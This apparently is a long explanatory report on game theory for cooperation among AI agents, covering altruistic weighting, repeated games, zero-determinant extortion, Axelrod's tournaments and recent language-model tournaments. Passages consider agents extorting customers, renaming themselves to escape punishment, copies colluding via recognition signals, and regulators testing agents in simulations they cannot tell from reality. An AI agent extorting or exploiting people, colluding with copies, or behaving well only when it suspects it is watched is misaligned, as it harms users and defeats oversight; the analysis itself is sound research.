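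Partial adoption of altruism does harm in an example from *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024), a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 22, 21, 20 and 1. If everyone defects, each agent gets 20. If three-quarters cooperate, the average falls to about 17.4, because many cooperators meet defectors and get 1. Altruists may still keep cooperating, because the average would fall further if a few of them stopped. The average exceeds 20 only if more than about 94% cooperate. This is an extreme case, since each agent gains only 1 from full cooperation but loses 19 when exploited. Still, it shows that a group can do worse than if everyone defected, even when most of its agents are altruistic.

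Caring agents can also be exploited, and caring more about others does not protect them. An agent that counts both users equally values being exploited by a defector at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1, so by its own standards it is right to cooperate, even though its user gets 0.

An agent can care about others without cooperating unconditionally. As second mover in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 2% of the time after it had defected. But when given the exact instructions that human participants had received, GPT-4o also cooperated with players who had defected. Conditional cooperation also requires an agent to see or predict the other player's move. Direct alignment has most to offer when moves are hidden and the players will not meet again, but that is also when caring agents are easiest to exploit.

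Cooperators do better if they often meet other cooperators. Suppose an agent meets a copy of itself with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a few cooperators among many defectors score better than the defectors if *r* is above 1/3. If *r* is above 1/2, cooperators score better whatever their share of the population.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, prove more generally that when preferences evolve and individuals cannot see one another's preferences, a mixture of selfishness and universalisation (doing what would be best for oneself if everyone did the same) is stable. The stable weight on universalisation depends on how strongly individuals tend to meet others like themselves. Agents that run on the same few commercial models may often meet near-copies of themselves, although different instructions from their owners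 could make those copies act differently.

### Coordination and whose welfare counts

The Centre for Human Progress notes that "coordination failures do not need bad actors", and even agents that share an objective can miscoordinate. Suppose two assistants want the only free slot on a service, and each cares equally about both users. The slot is wasted if both request it, because their requests clash, or if both hold back. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to request it, the slot is wasted half the time, and more concern for each other would not help.

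Defenders of direct alignment can reply that this problem is easier than a social dilemma. Assistants with the same objective have no reason to lie about their plans, and they would keep to a convention, such as giving the slot to whoever asked first, without penalties. But they need a way to communicate or a shared convention, which separate developers may not have given them.

Deciding whose welfare an agent should count, and by how much, is harder. An agent with *a* = 0.4 that is selling a used car still bargains for a good price, because each pound the seller gains costs the buyer only a pound. But it discloses a fault if hiding it would gain the seller £100 and cost the buyer more than £150. Some sellers would approve, and others would consider the agent disloyal. The buyer also has a reason to exaggerate any loss, because the agent gives way when the loss is large enough.

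In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) object to judging outcomes by the sum of payoffs. That standard could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They propose adding the logarithms of the payoffs instead, so that a loss counts more when it falls on someone who has little.

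This change can also protect an agent's own user. If the designer adds 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the payoffs become 6, 4, 2 and 1. An agent then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors if it counts the logarithm of the other's payoff between about 0.29 and 0.63 times as much as the logarithm of its own. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and the range changes if the designer adds a different number.

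People also disagree about what is fair. The Centre for Human Progress cites a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in rural Missouri, in which people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. A developer that trains one standard of fairness into a model used around the world imposes it on users who would have chosen another.

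## What repeated-game theory promises and what it leaves open

Even a selfish agent may have a reason to cooperate if it deals with the same partner repeatedly, because that partner can respond later to what it does now. Repetition is the best-known cooperation mechanism. It needs no contract, payment or outside enforcer, but the relationship must last long enough, and each partner must be able to see and remember what the other did.

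### How long the relationship must last

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round they play another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. Each uses a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round as punishment.

If A always cooperates, it expects a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

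3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A gains 2 by defecting and then loses 2 in every later round, so defecting doesn't benefit A if the expected number of later rounds is at least one. The expected number of rounds, including the first, is 1/(1 − δ), so the threshold corresponds to two rounds on average.

Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, punishes less. A player who defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. The player gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the threat deters this only if 3δ is at least 2, or δ ≥ 2/3, which means the game lasts at least three rounds on average. Defecting forever no longer beats cooperating once δ reaches 0.5, as before, so alternating between defecting and cooperating is the more tempting plan.

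Both thresholds are low. Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament in which programs played this game with the same payoffs. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that its rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, which implies an expected length of about 289 rounds.

The thresholds rise if a player is impatient or the punishment is mild. A player who values the next round at 90% of the present one needs a continuation probability of about 0.56 under permanent punishment. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, even a patient player would need a probability of 2/3.

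Tit for Tat's threat to retaliate also may not be credible. Suppose A defects once by accident. If B retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B lets the defection pass, it gets 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 2/3. So when the relationship is long enough for the threat to deter A, B would rather not carry it out. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every player's strategy remains its best reply even after someone has deviated. Permanent punishment meets this condition, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

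### What the folk theorem allows

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to almost any repeated game. If the players are patient and likely enough to keep meeting, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a precise version. Let *gᵢ* be player *i*'s payoff in a single round. Its minimax payoff *mᵢ* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

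*mᵢ* = min (over the others' actions) max (over *i*'s own actions) *gᵢ*.

In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since B can hold A to 1 by defecting and A can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. A set of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the outcomes in the table. For every feasible set (*v*₁, …, *vₙ*) with *vᵢ* > *mᵢ* for every player, there is some δ* below 1 such that, whenever δ is at least δ*, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which each player *i* averages *vᵢ*. The average gives later rounds less weight:

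*vᵢ* = (1 − δ)(*gᵢ* in round 1 + δ × *gᵢ* in round 2 + δ² × *gᵢ* in round 3 + …).

The theorem assumes that players observe one another's past moves and can coordinate using a public random signal, such as a coin toss that everyone sees. In the proof, players follow the agreed pattern and hold anyone who departs from it to its minimax payoff forever. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed when players would carry out such threats. Two players can always make the threats credible. With three or more, the punishers may need a reward for punishing, so the game must allow their payoffs to rise without the offender's rising too.

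The theorem allows very unequal patterns of play. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. Over a long relationship, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. B accepts this because it would average only 1 if both defected, and the pattern is stable if δ is at least about 0.84. According to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, one player earns more than the other in most of the equilibria that repetition adds.

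Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish agents but does not ensure it. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, however long the relationship, because a player whose partner always defects only loses by cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games.

Agents that follow different cooperative equilibria can also punish each other. If A follows the unequal pattern above while B expects full cooperation and punishes defection permanently, A's first defection sets off retaliation, and each gets 1 from the fourth round on. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition led language models to cooperate, but that this cooperation fell sharply when their co-players varied. A platform could help by publishing a default rule for its visitors. It would not have to enforce the rule if agents expected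 one another to follow it and to punish departures.

### A known last round

Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, their choices cannot affect any later round, so both defect. In the ninth, both know that they will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. The only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round, and the same would be true of a game with a thousand rounds.

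The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025) discusses a stronger claim, that cooperation unravels even if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. This would cover a shopkeeper and a customer, who can be sure they will never make more than a trillion transactions. But the argument requires each of them to work out exactly when future business becomes too unlikely to matter, and to know that the other has done the same. That is hard to believe of people, but two software agents with a fixed contract might come closer.

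In practice, people in long games with a known end behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. A little doubt about the other player's strategy can explain this. Suppose A thinks that B either always defects or plays Tit for Tat. If B always defects, A loses 1 by opening with cooperation. If B plays Tit for Tat, A can cooperate until the last round and then defect, which over *n* rounds earns it 2*n* − 2 more than defecting throughout. Opening with cooperation is therefore better if the chance that B plays Tit for Tat is above 1/(2*n* − 1), which is about 5% in a game of ten rounds and 0.5% in a game of a hundred.

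Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a small chance of facing some odd type of opponent can support any outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game, depending on the type, so doubt does not favour cooperation in particular. Hiding when the game will end is safer. Tewolde and colleagues do this by tossing a weighted coin after each round to decide whether the game continues. But if an agent has a published deadline or a fixed budget of calls, its partners don't have this uncertainty.

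### Mistakes and hidden moves

The thresholds above assume that nobody ever makes a wrong move. Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and A defects by mistake. In the next round B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they go on taking turns to defect. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. If both are defecting, a further mistake starts the alternation again. Over a long game they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating together, half taking turns to defect and a quarter defecting together, so each averages

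(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Two players choosing at random would do equally well. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. If each move has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Permanent punishment does worse still, because one mistake ends cooperation for good and the average payoff falls towards 1.

One remedy is for each player to forgive some defections at random. If a player forgives with probability *g*, an opponent who defects once gains 2 and then expects to lose 3(1 − *g*), so a patient opponent has no reason to defect as long as *g* is at most 1/3. Two such players each average close to 3 per round when mistakes are rare.

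Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After a mistake, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. But with these payoffs, a player who defects deliberately gets 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes. Two rounds of cooperation give the same total, but defecting gives more of it in the first round, so even a slightly impatient player would defect.

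Players may also fail to see what their partners did. Suppose both agents rely on a shared log that records only a fraction *m* of defections. A defection still gains 2, but it now sets off permanent punishment only with probability *m*, so cooperation is stable if δ is at least 1/(1 + *m*). The relationship must then last at least three rounds on average if the log records half of all defections, and at least eleven if it records one in ten.

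A longer relationship can therefore make up for missed defections, but false reports are harder to deal with. If a log sometimes records defections that never happened, two innocent agents will eventually turn against each other. Fudenberg and Maskin note that when outcomes depend partly on chance and nobody sees the moves directly, even very patient players may not come close to what perfectly patient ones could achieve. For instance, an assistant that finds a shared service slow may not know whether others broke the norm or demand rose.

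Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a way to deal with hidden moves that would be hard to use on people. A financial regulator that cannot detect a harmful trading strategy in the real market could run copies of the trading agents in a simulated one, where it can see the strategy and impose real fines. An agent that cannot tell which market it is in has a reason to behave well in both.

### Groups and changing partners

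In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and the group shares the result. Suppose every player contributes until someone fails to, after which nobody contributes. Cooperation is then stable if δ is at least (*n* − 2)/(2*n* − 2). This threshold is 1/3 for four players and just under 1/2 for 256, so in theory large groups are hardly a problem.

Mistakes change this, especially in large groups. If each player has a 1% chance of failing to contribute in any round, at least one failure occurs in about 4% of rounds among four players and in about 92% among 256. The large group would probably stop cooperating after the first round. A more tolerant rule, such as contributing as long as 90% of the others did, survives occasional failures but also lets players free-ride as long as not too many do.

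When agents deal with one partner at a time, they can punish an offender without punishing anyone else, but the punishment may come late. Suppose *N* agents pair off at random each round, and each permanently punishes only those who have defected against it. A defector meets the same victim in only one round out of *N* − 1 on average. Cooperation is stable if δ is at least (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the agents must expect to play at least as many rounds as there are agents.

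Agents that share news of defections can punish them sooner. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which such news spreads through a network. As conditions gradually worsened in the experiments, the largest set of players that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everybody to nobody. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this "a rather brittle solution", and a platform may have little warning before cooperation collapses.

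### Extortion

In an endless game between two players, one of them can tie the other's payoff to its own. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied strategies that choose each move at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous round. They found that player X can choose these probabilities so that, whatever Y does, the long-run average payoffs *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ satisfy

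α*s*ₓ + β*s*ᵧ + γ = 0,

where X picks the constants α, β and γ within limits. They call such strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. An extortion strategy uses the relation to claim a larger share of everything above the payoff for mutual defection:

*s*ₓ − 1 = χ(*s*ᵧ − 1), with χ greater than 1.

The table gives three zero-determinant strategies from the Stanford Encyclopedia's account. The first four rows show X's probability of cooperating after each outcome.

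| | Tit for Tat | Extortion, χ = 2 | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |
| **X cooperated, Y defected** | 0 | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| **X defected, Y cooperated** | 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Relation between payoffs** | *s*ₓ = *s*ᵧ | *s*ₓ − 1 = 2(*s*ᵧ − 1) | *s*ₓ − 3 = 2(*s*ᵧ − 3) |
| **Payoffs if Y always cooperates (X, Y)** | 3, 3 | 3.5, 2.25 | 3, 3 |

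Suppose Y always cooperates with the extortioner, X. After mutual cooperation, X defects with probability 1/8, and after defecting, it returns to cooperation with probability 3/8. X therefore cooperates three-quarters of the time and averages 3.5, while Y averages 2.25. Y cannot do better with any other strategy, because anything it does to raise its own payoff raises X's excess over 1 by twice as much. A longer memory would not help Y either. With χ = 3, Y's best strategy gives X about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. As χ increases further, Y's best payoff approaches 1 and Y has less reason to cooperate.

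This matters for agents that learn by trial and error. Press and Dyson simulated a player that repeatedly adjusted its strategy to raise its own score against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5. In every run the player ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. A player that expects the extortioner to adapt can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms. Refusing lowers both players' scores, and it doesn't help if the extortioner's strategy never changes.

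*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. An owner might therefore gain by making it clear that its agent will not bargain.

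Extortion does worse when it spreads. When two extortioners meet, each demands the larger share of any gain above 1. Both demands can be met only if there is no gain, so each gets 1. An extortioner also gets 1 against Tit for Tat, which equalises the two players' payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concludes that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) likewise finds that extortioners fail except in very small populations, and that selection favours generous strategies, which accept the larger share of any shortfall below 3.

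These results are less reassuring for a market with one dominant seller than for a large population of equals. A seller's agent that deals with thousands of customers, each represented by a separate agent, rarely meets another extortioner. It would therefore have little reason to stop extorting customers, even if extortion gained its owner nothing against other sellers.

### No strategy is safe from every invader

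Selection pressure also makes it important whether a few agents with another strategy can displace a cooperative strategy that most agents follow. Let *V*(*i*, *j*) be the payoff to strategy *i* against strategy *j*. A population playing *i* drives out any small group playing *j* if *V*(*i*, *i*) > *V*(*j*, *i*), or if these are equal and *V*(*i*, *j*) > *V*(*j*, *j*).

No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this condition against every *j*. For any *i*, some other strategy *j* behaves exactly as *i* does when it meets *i* or itself, and differs only in situations that never arise between them. All four payoffs are then equal, so *j* does as well as *i* and is not driven out.

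Such newcomers can make a population easier for others to invade. In a population of Tit for Tat players, agents that always cooperate earn the same as everyone else, and their share may grow by chance. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a few permanent defectors arrive. They average 1.4 per round against Tit for Tat and 5 against unconditional cooperators, while the residents average about 3. The defectors start to spread once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population. Developers could cause the same result if they made agents more trusting because the agents had met no defectors.

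Bad equilibria can be invaded too. In a population of permanent defectors, an extortioner earns the same as everyone else, so it can spread by chance. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes this as a way out of universal defection, since more cooperative strategies can then spread.

Cooperative strategies do have an advantage under a less strict requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak asked how large an invading group a population could withstand. No strategy withstands every group as large as its own population. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once come close to that limit when the continuation probability is near 1, and every strategy that comes close cooperates almost all the time. The proof assumes that players make no mistakes, and a series of small invasions could still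 wear the population down.

### Copying, resetting and renaming agents

Software agents fit some of these assumptions better than people do. They can keep exact records, and they may deal with one another thousands of times a day, which makes another round nearly certain. But the theory also assumes that a player keeps the same identity and that its partners can recognise it, and an agent's owner can easily change both.

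Repeated play can sustain cooperation without an enforcer, but if agents can take new names for free, somebody must charge for names or treat strangers harshly. Otherwise, an agent whose partners always cooperate with strangers can defect, rename itself and defect again, getting 5 in every round. A fee of at least 2 for each new name would remove the gain. Alternatively, established agents could defect against each newcomer for one round and require it to cooperate anyway. An agent that keeps renaming itself would then alternate between 0 and 5, the pattern that Tit for Tat deters when δ is at least 2/3. Honest newcomers would also get 0 instead of 3 in their first round.

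Resetting an agent's memory weakens the threat of retaliation that protects it. A Tit for Tat agent that sometimes loses its record of the previous round and cooperates by default looks to its partner like an agent that forgives at random. If it forgets more than a third of the time, a patient partner has reason to exploit it. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that developers may make agents forget on purpose, for example to protect privacy. Storing the record outside the agent would preserve the threat, but whoever held the record would have the information the reset was meant to remove.

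Copying an agent lets one owner appear as many players. In a 2004 tournament described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, a team from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 entries. Its programs recognised one another by an opening sequence of moves, and most then sacrificed their own scores to raise that of a chosen program, which won. Such signals can also arise without anyone designing them. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to survive in evolving populations, and those that best resisted invaders used signals of this kind.

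If each copy has its own name, its partners can punish it without affecting the owner's other copies, and the owner can retire it. If all the copies share one name, a single defection puts the owner's dealings with every partner at risk. That gives the owner a much stronger reason to keep all of them honest, but one faulty or hijacked copy can also lead partners to stop cooperating with the rest.

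## Axelrod's tournaments and what their reruns changed

Repeated-game theory shows that many strategies can support cooperation, but it doesn't tell a player which one to use. No strategy is best against every opponent, even for a very patient player. Such a player should defect from the first round against a program that always cooperates, but cooperate from the first round against grim trigger. If it doesn't know which one it faces, it can't be sure which first move is best.

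Robert Axelrod looked for a practical answer by inviting people to submit programs that would play one another. He published the results of two such tournaments in 1980, and Tit for Tat won both.

### Two wins for Tit for Tat

Axelrod (1984) recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that game theorists from five disciplines sent 14 programs to the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest average score won. In a match, two programs that always cooperate get 600 points each, and two that always defect get 200 each. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and averaged about 504.

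Axelrod calls a program nice if it never defects first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The eight best entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the other entries averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points against one another, so each benefited from the others' presence.

Programs that defected without provocation tended to lose more points than they gained by it. An entry called JOSS played Tit for Tat but defected 10% of the time after the other player had cooperated. In one match against Tit for Tat, JOSS made its first such defection in round 6, and the two programs began to take turns defecting. After JOSS made another in round 25, both programs defected until the end. JOSS finished with 241 points and Tit for Tat with 236.

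A more forgiving program would have done better than Tit for Tat. Axelrod had sent prospective entrants a sample program, now called Tit for Two Tats, that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It would have averaged 532 points and won, but nobody submitted it.

Entrants to the second tournament received a detailed report on the first. They sent in 62 programs from six countries, and Axelrod added one that chose its moves at random, for a total of 63. He kept the match lengths secret so that no program could know which round was last and defect in it. He drew five lengths beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds), and every pair played one match of each length. Anyone could submit Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

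The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th. This time, some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these programs, TESTER, defects in the first round and backs down if the other player retaliates. Otherwise it soon starts defecting in every second round. Tit for Two Tats never faces two defections in a row, so it never retaliates, and from then on TESTER averages 4 points a round while Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5. But TESTER did badly against other opponents and came 46th.

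Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It retaliates at once, which discourages further defections, and it forgives after one round, so cooperation can resume. It is also clear enough for other players to learn that they do better by cooperating with it. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won the tournaments by doing fairly well with almost everyone.

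### Rebuilding the second tournament

Some of the programs make random choices, so luck affects the result of any single tournament. Nobody can rerun the first tournament, because only Axelrod's report on it survives. The Fortran code for the second tournament's programs still exists, although the code that ran the tournament does not. Knight and colleagues ran these original programs, with the few changes that modern software required, rather than rewriting them from descriptions. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times with Axelrod's five match lengths.

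Tit for Tat won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's little-known program k42r, which came third in the original tournament, won about 31%. Seven other programs shared the rest. Tit for Tat averaged 2.88 points a round, and k42r averaged 2.86.

With different random numbers, Axelrod might well have announced k42r as the winner. It usually plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and starts defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative. A win for k42r would still have supported reciprocity, but it would have been weak evidence that strategies should be simple.

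The rerun mostly reproduced the original ranking. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, but usually by no more than three. Danny Champion's program fell the furthest, from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues found an error in its code that could carry over a count of the opponent's cooperative moves from one match to the next. They corrected the error but could not tell whether it had affected the original result.

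Programs in the reruns cooperated 75% of the time on average, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the publicity from the first tournament, since many entrants wrote programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it. Tit for Tat itself cooperated 92% of the time. Because it rarely had to retaliate, it mostly avoided the long runs of mutual retaliation that are its main weakness.

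### Changing the field

Even in the first tournament, the order at the top depended heavily on DOWNING, a program that came tenth. DOWNING estimated how its opponent responded to its moves and chose its own moves accordingly. It initially assumed that opponents would not respond, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat's replies led it to estimate that cooperating would earn more points, and Tit for Tat averaged 597 points against it. Six of the other seven nice programs got between 158 and 309. If Tit for Tat had got only 309 against DOWNING, its overall average would have fallen to about 485, below the runner-up's 500.

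Axelrod also checked how much the second tournament's result depended on the mix of opponents. He divided the influences on each program's score into six parts and made each part in turn five times as important. Tit for Tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments. A program that had come 49th in the real tournament won the other.

Knight and colleagues tested the same question by adding strategies from a modern software library to the original field. Tit for Tat wins the original field outright by average score. When they added 209 other strategies one at a time, it lost first place in 32 cases, 31 of them to k42r. It won about 61% of the tournaments with three added strategies and 75% of those with four. Tit for Tat is therefore hard to displace while the original entries make up most of the field, though larger changes to the field had more effect.

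| Field | Average cooperation | Winner | k42r and Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original 63 programs** | 75% | Tit for Tat | k42r second |
| **Original 63, with 1% of moves reversed** | 65% | Another original program | k42r 10th, Tit for Tat lower |
| **Original 63 plus Stewart and Plotkin's strategies** | 73% | A generous zero-determinant strategy | k42r second, Tit for Tat fourth |
| **272 strategies** | 63% | A trained strategy | k42r 16th, Tit for Tat lower |

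Random mistakes hurt Tit for Tat, as theory predicts. With 1% of moves reversed, it cooperated 70% of the time. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than the average player. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included mistakes. But people who deploy AI agents may face the same problem if conditions differ from those the developers planned for.

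Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had assembled their strategies in 2012 to test Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies, which can tie an opponent's payoff to the player's own. In the combined field, a generous zero-determinant strategy won, and a version of Tit for Tat that forgives some defections at random came third. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking, so the ability to tie payoffs together did not guarantee a high rank.

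Eleven of the top 15 strategies in the field of 272 had been trained, meaning that a computer had repeatedly adjusted them to raise their scores. They cooperated with other strong strategies and exploited weak ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), their developers trained them specifically to win such tournaments, using collections of strategies from the same library. Since 209 of the 272 entrants came from this library, the trained strategies had practised against much of the field. The result is good evidence that Tit for Tat is not the best strategy everywhere, but weaker evidence that the trained strategies would beat unfamiliar opponents.

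Some of the original programs did better in this large field when errors reversed a few moves. The best of them came fifth at an error rate of 1% and third at 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that these programs were too elaborate for Axelrod's cooperative field but had features that helped in a harsher one.

The results also depended on the scoring rule. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer* points out that Tit for Tat cannot finish ahead of any opponent in a match. It won both tournaments on points, but it would have scored zero if Axelrod had counted matches won instead.

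### New rules for success

Axelrod turned his results into four pieces of advice for players. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested this advice on a much larger scale in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had a fixed number of rounds, others ended at random, and in half of all the tournaments moves could go wrong. Based on the results, they revised Axelrod's advice.

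| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Don't be the first to defect if mistakes are absent or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Reciprocate, but retaliate more readily in short matches and forgive more when moves can go wrong |
| Don't be too clever | Being clever is fine |
| | Adapt to the environment, including how much others cooperate |

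Axelrod used "envy" to mean judging success by whether one outscores the other player, and he warned that it leads to defection and retaliation. The winners in the larger study were often somewhat envious, but less so than strategies that try to extort from everyone. Glynatsi and colleagues think the winners may have exploited weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Telling them apart takes some sophistication, which would explain why cleverness helped.

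The evidence for forgiveness is mixed. Winners of tournaments with mistakes often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them. But across all entrants, more forgiving strategies tended to rank lower, even when moves could go wrong. After allowing for other features of the strategies, Glynatsi and colleagues found that forgiveness hurt performance least in tournaments with mistakes and a fixed length, and most in tournaments that had no mistakes and ended at random.

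Glynatsi and colleagues also found that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. Tit for Tat comes close to this by copying its opponents, which may help explain its early success. But the average is only a rough guide. In the 272-strategy tournament, the winner cooperated 76% of the time and the average player 63%. In the larger study's fixed-length tournaments, more cooperative strategies tended to rank higher when there were no mistakes and lower when there were.

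No strategy was best in every kind of tournament. A strategy called DBS, designed to cope with mistakes, had the best median rank when moves could go wrong in matches of fixed length. It came 13th without mistakes and was outside the top 15 when matches ended at random. Tit for Tat was outside the top 15 in all four kinds of tournament. One strategy that had been trained with mistakes ranked among the top four in each. Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies prepared for mistakes tended to adapt better to other conditions.

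### Why a winner may not last

A tournament measures how well a strategy does against one mix of opponents, and that mix changes if people copy the winner. Suppose ten programs play long matches against one another and against copies of themselves. Six always cooperate, three play Tit for Tat and one always defects. Ignoring the first round, the defector wins with an average of 3.4 points a round, while Tit for Tat averages 2.8. If all ten owners then switched to always defecting, each would get 1 point a round.

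With only two unconditional cooperators and seven Tit for Tat players, the defector would average 1.8 and Tit for Tat would still average 2.8. The defector would now lose the tournament, although neither program had changed.

Axelrod simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. In each generation, a program's share of the population was proportional to its previous share multiplied by its average score. Paul Harrington's program, the only one of the top 15 that was not nice, had come eighth by doing well against weak opponents. It spread for about 200 generations, declined as those opponents disappeared, and had died out by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat kept its lead throughout.

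The simulation included only the original entries, so it could not show whether Tit for Tat would withstand new ones. New strategies that always cooperate can spread among Tit for Tat players, which then allows defectors to spread too.

A population of permanent defectors can resist a lone cooperative newcomer, but not always a small group of them. With a continuation probability of 0.9, two defectors expect 10 points each over a match, two Tit for Tat players expect 30 each, and a Tit for Tat player expects 9 against a defector. If a fraction *p* of a Tit for Tat player's matches are with others like itself, its average is 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which is more than the 10 that defectors get from each other once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A platform trying to establish cooperation might therefore begin with a group of reciprocating agents that often deal with one another.

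### Choosing rules for a whole population

The revised rules are advice for one competitor, and following them may not be good for everyone else. An agent that exploits a cooperator gains less than the cooperator loses. Agents that cooperate only as much as others do can also keep cooperation in a population low. A platform that gave more business to its highest-scoring agents could reward exploitation.

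Reciprocity is still a sensible default where most agents already cooperate, deal with one another for a long time and seldom make mistakes. Agents need to forgive more where mistakes are common, and they should retaliate sooner where relationships are short. A platform that prescribed the same degree of forgiveness everywhere would get some of these cases wrong. Exploiters would also know exactly how much they could defect without retaliation, which was the problem with Tit for Two Tats in the second tournament.

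Developers face the same difficulty if they train a model to use one fixed strategy in many settings. Training against varied opponents and occasional mistakes may help, but a score-maximising agent could still learn to exploit weak opponents. A platform owner can instead change the conditions. Keeping partners together for longer and letting agents correct mistaken moves can make the platform more like the tournaments that Tit for Tat won.

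## Tournaments among language models

Axelrod's entrants wrote their own programs, but in more recent tournaments language models choose the moves or write the strategies. If a model plays differently when researchers change the rules, it is responding to incentives. Differences between models under the same rules, or in one model's play after a new instruction, come from the models' dispositions or abilities. Several of these studies vary both the rules and the models or instructions, so some of their results bear on incentive design and others on direct alignment.

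### When the game may end soon

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. In six of them, one model from OpenAI and one from Google played alongside ten standard strategies, including Tit for Tat and grim trigger. Each of the 12 kinds of player began with two copies, and all 24 played one another. Before every move, a model received the usual payoffs, the match history, the chance of the match ending after each round and the goal of maximising its total score. It then explained its reasoning and chose a move. After each of the first four phases, the kinds that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them.

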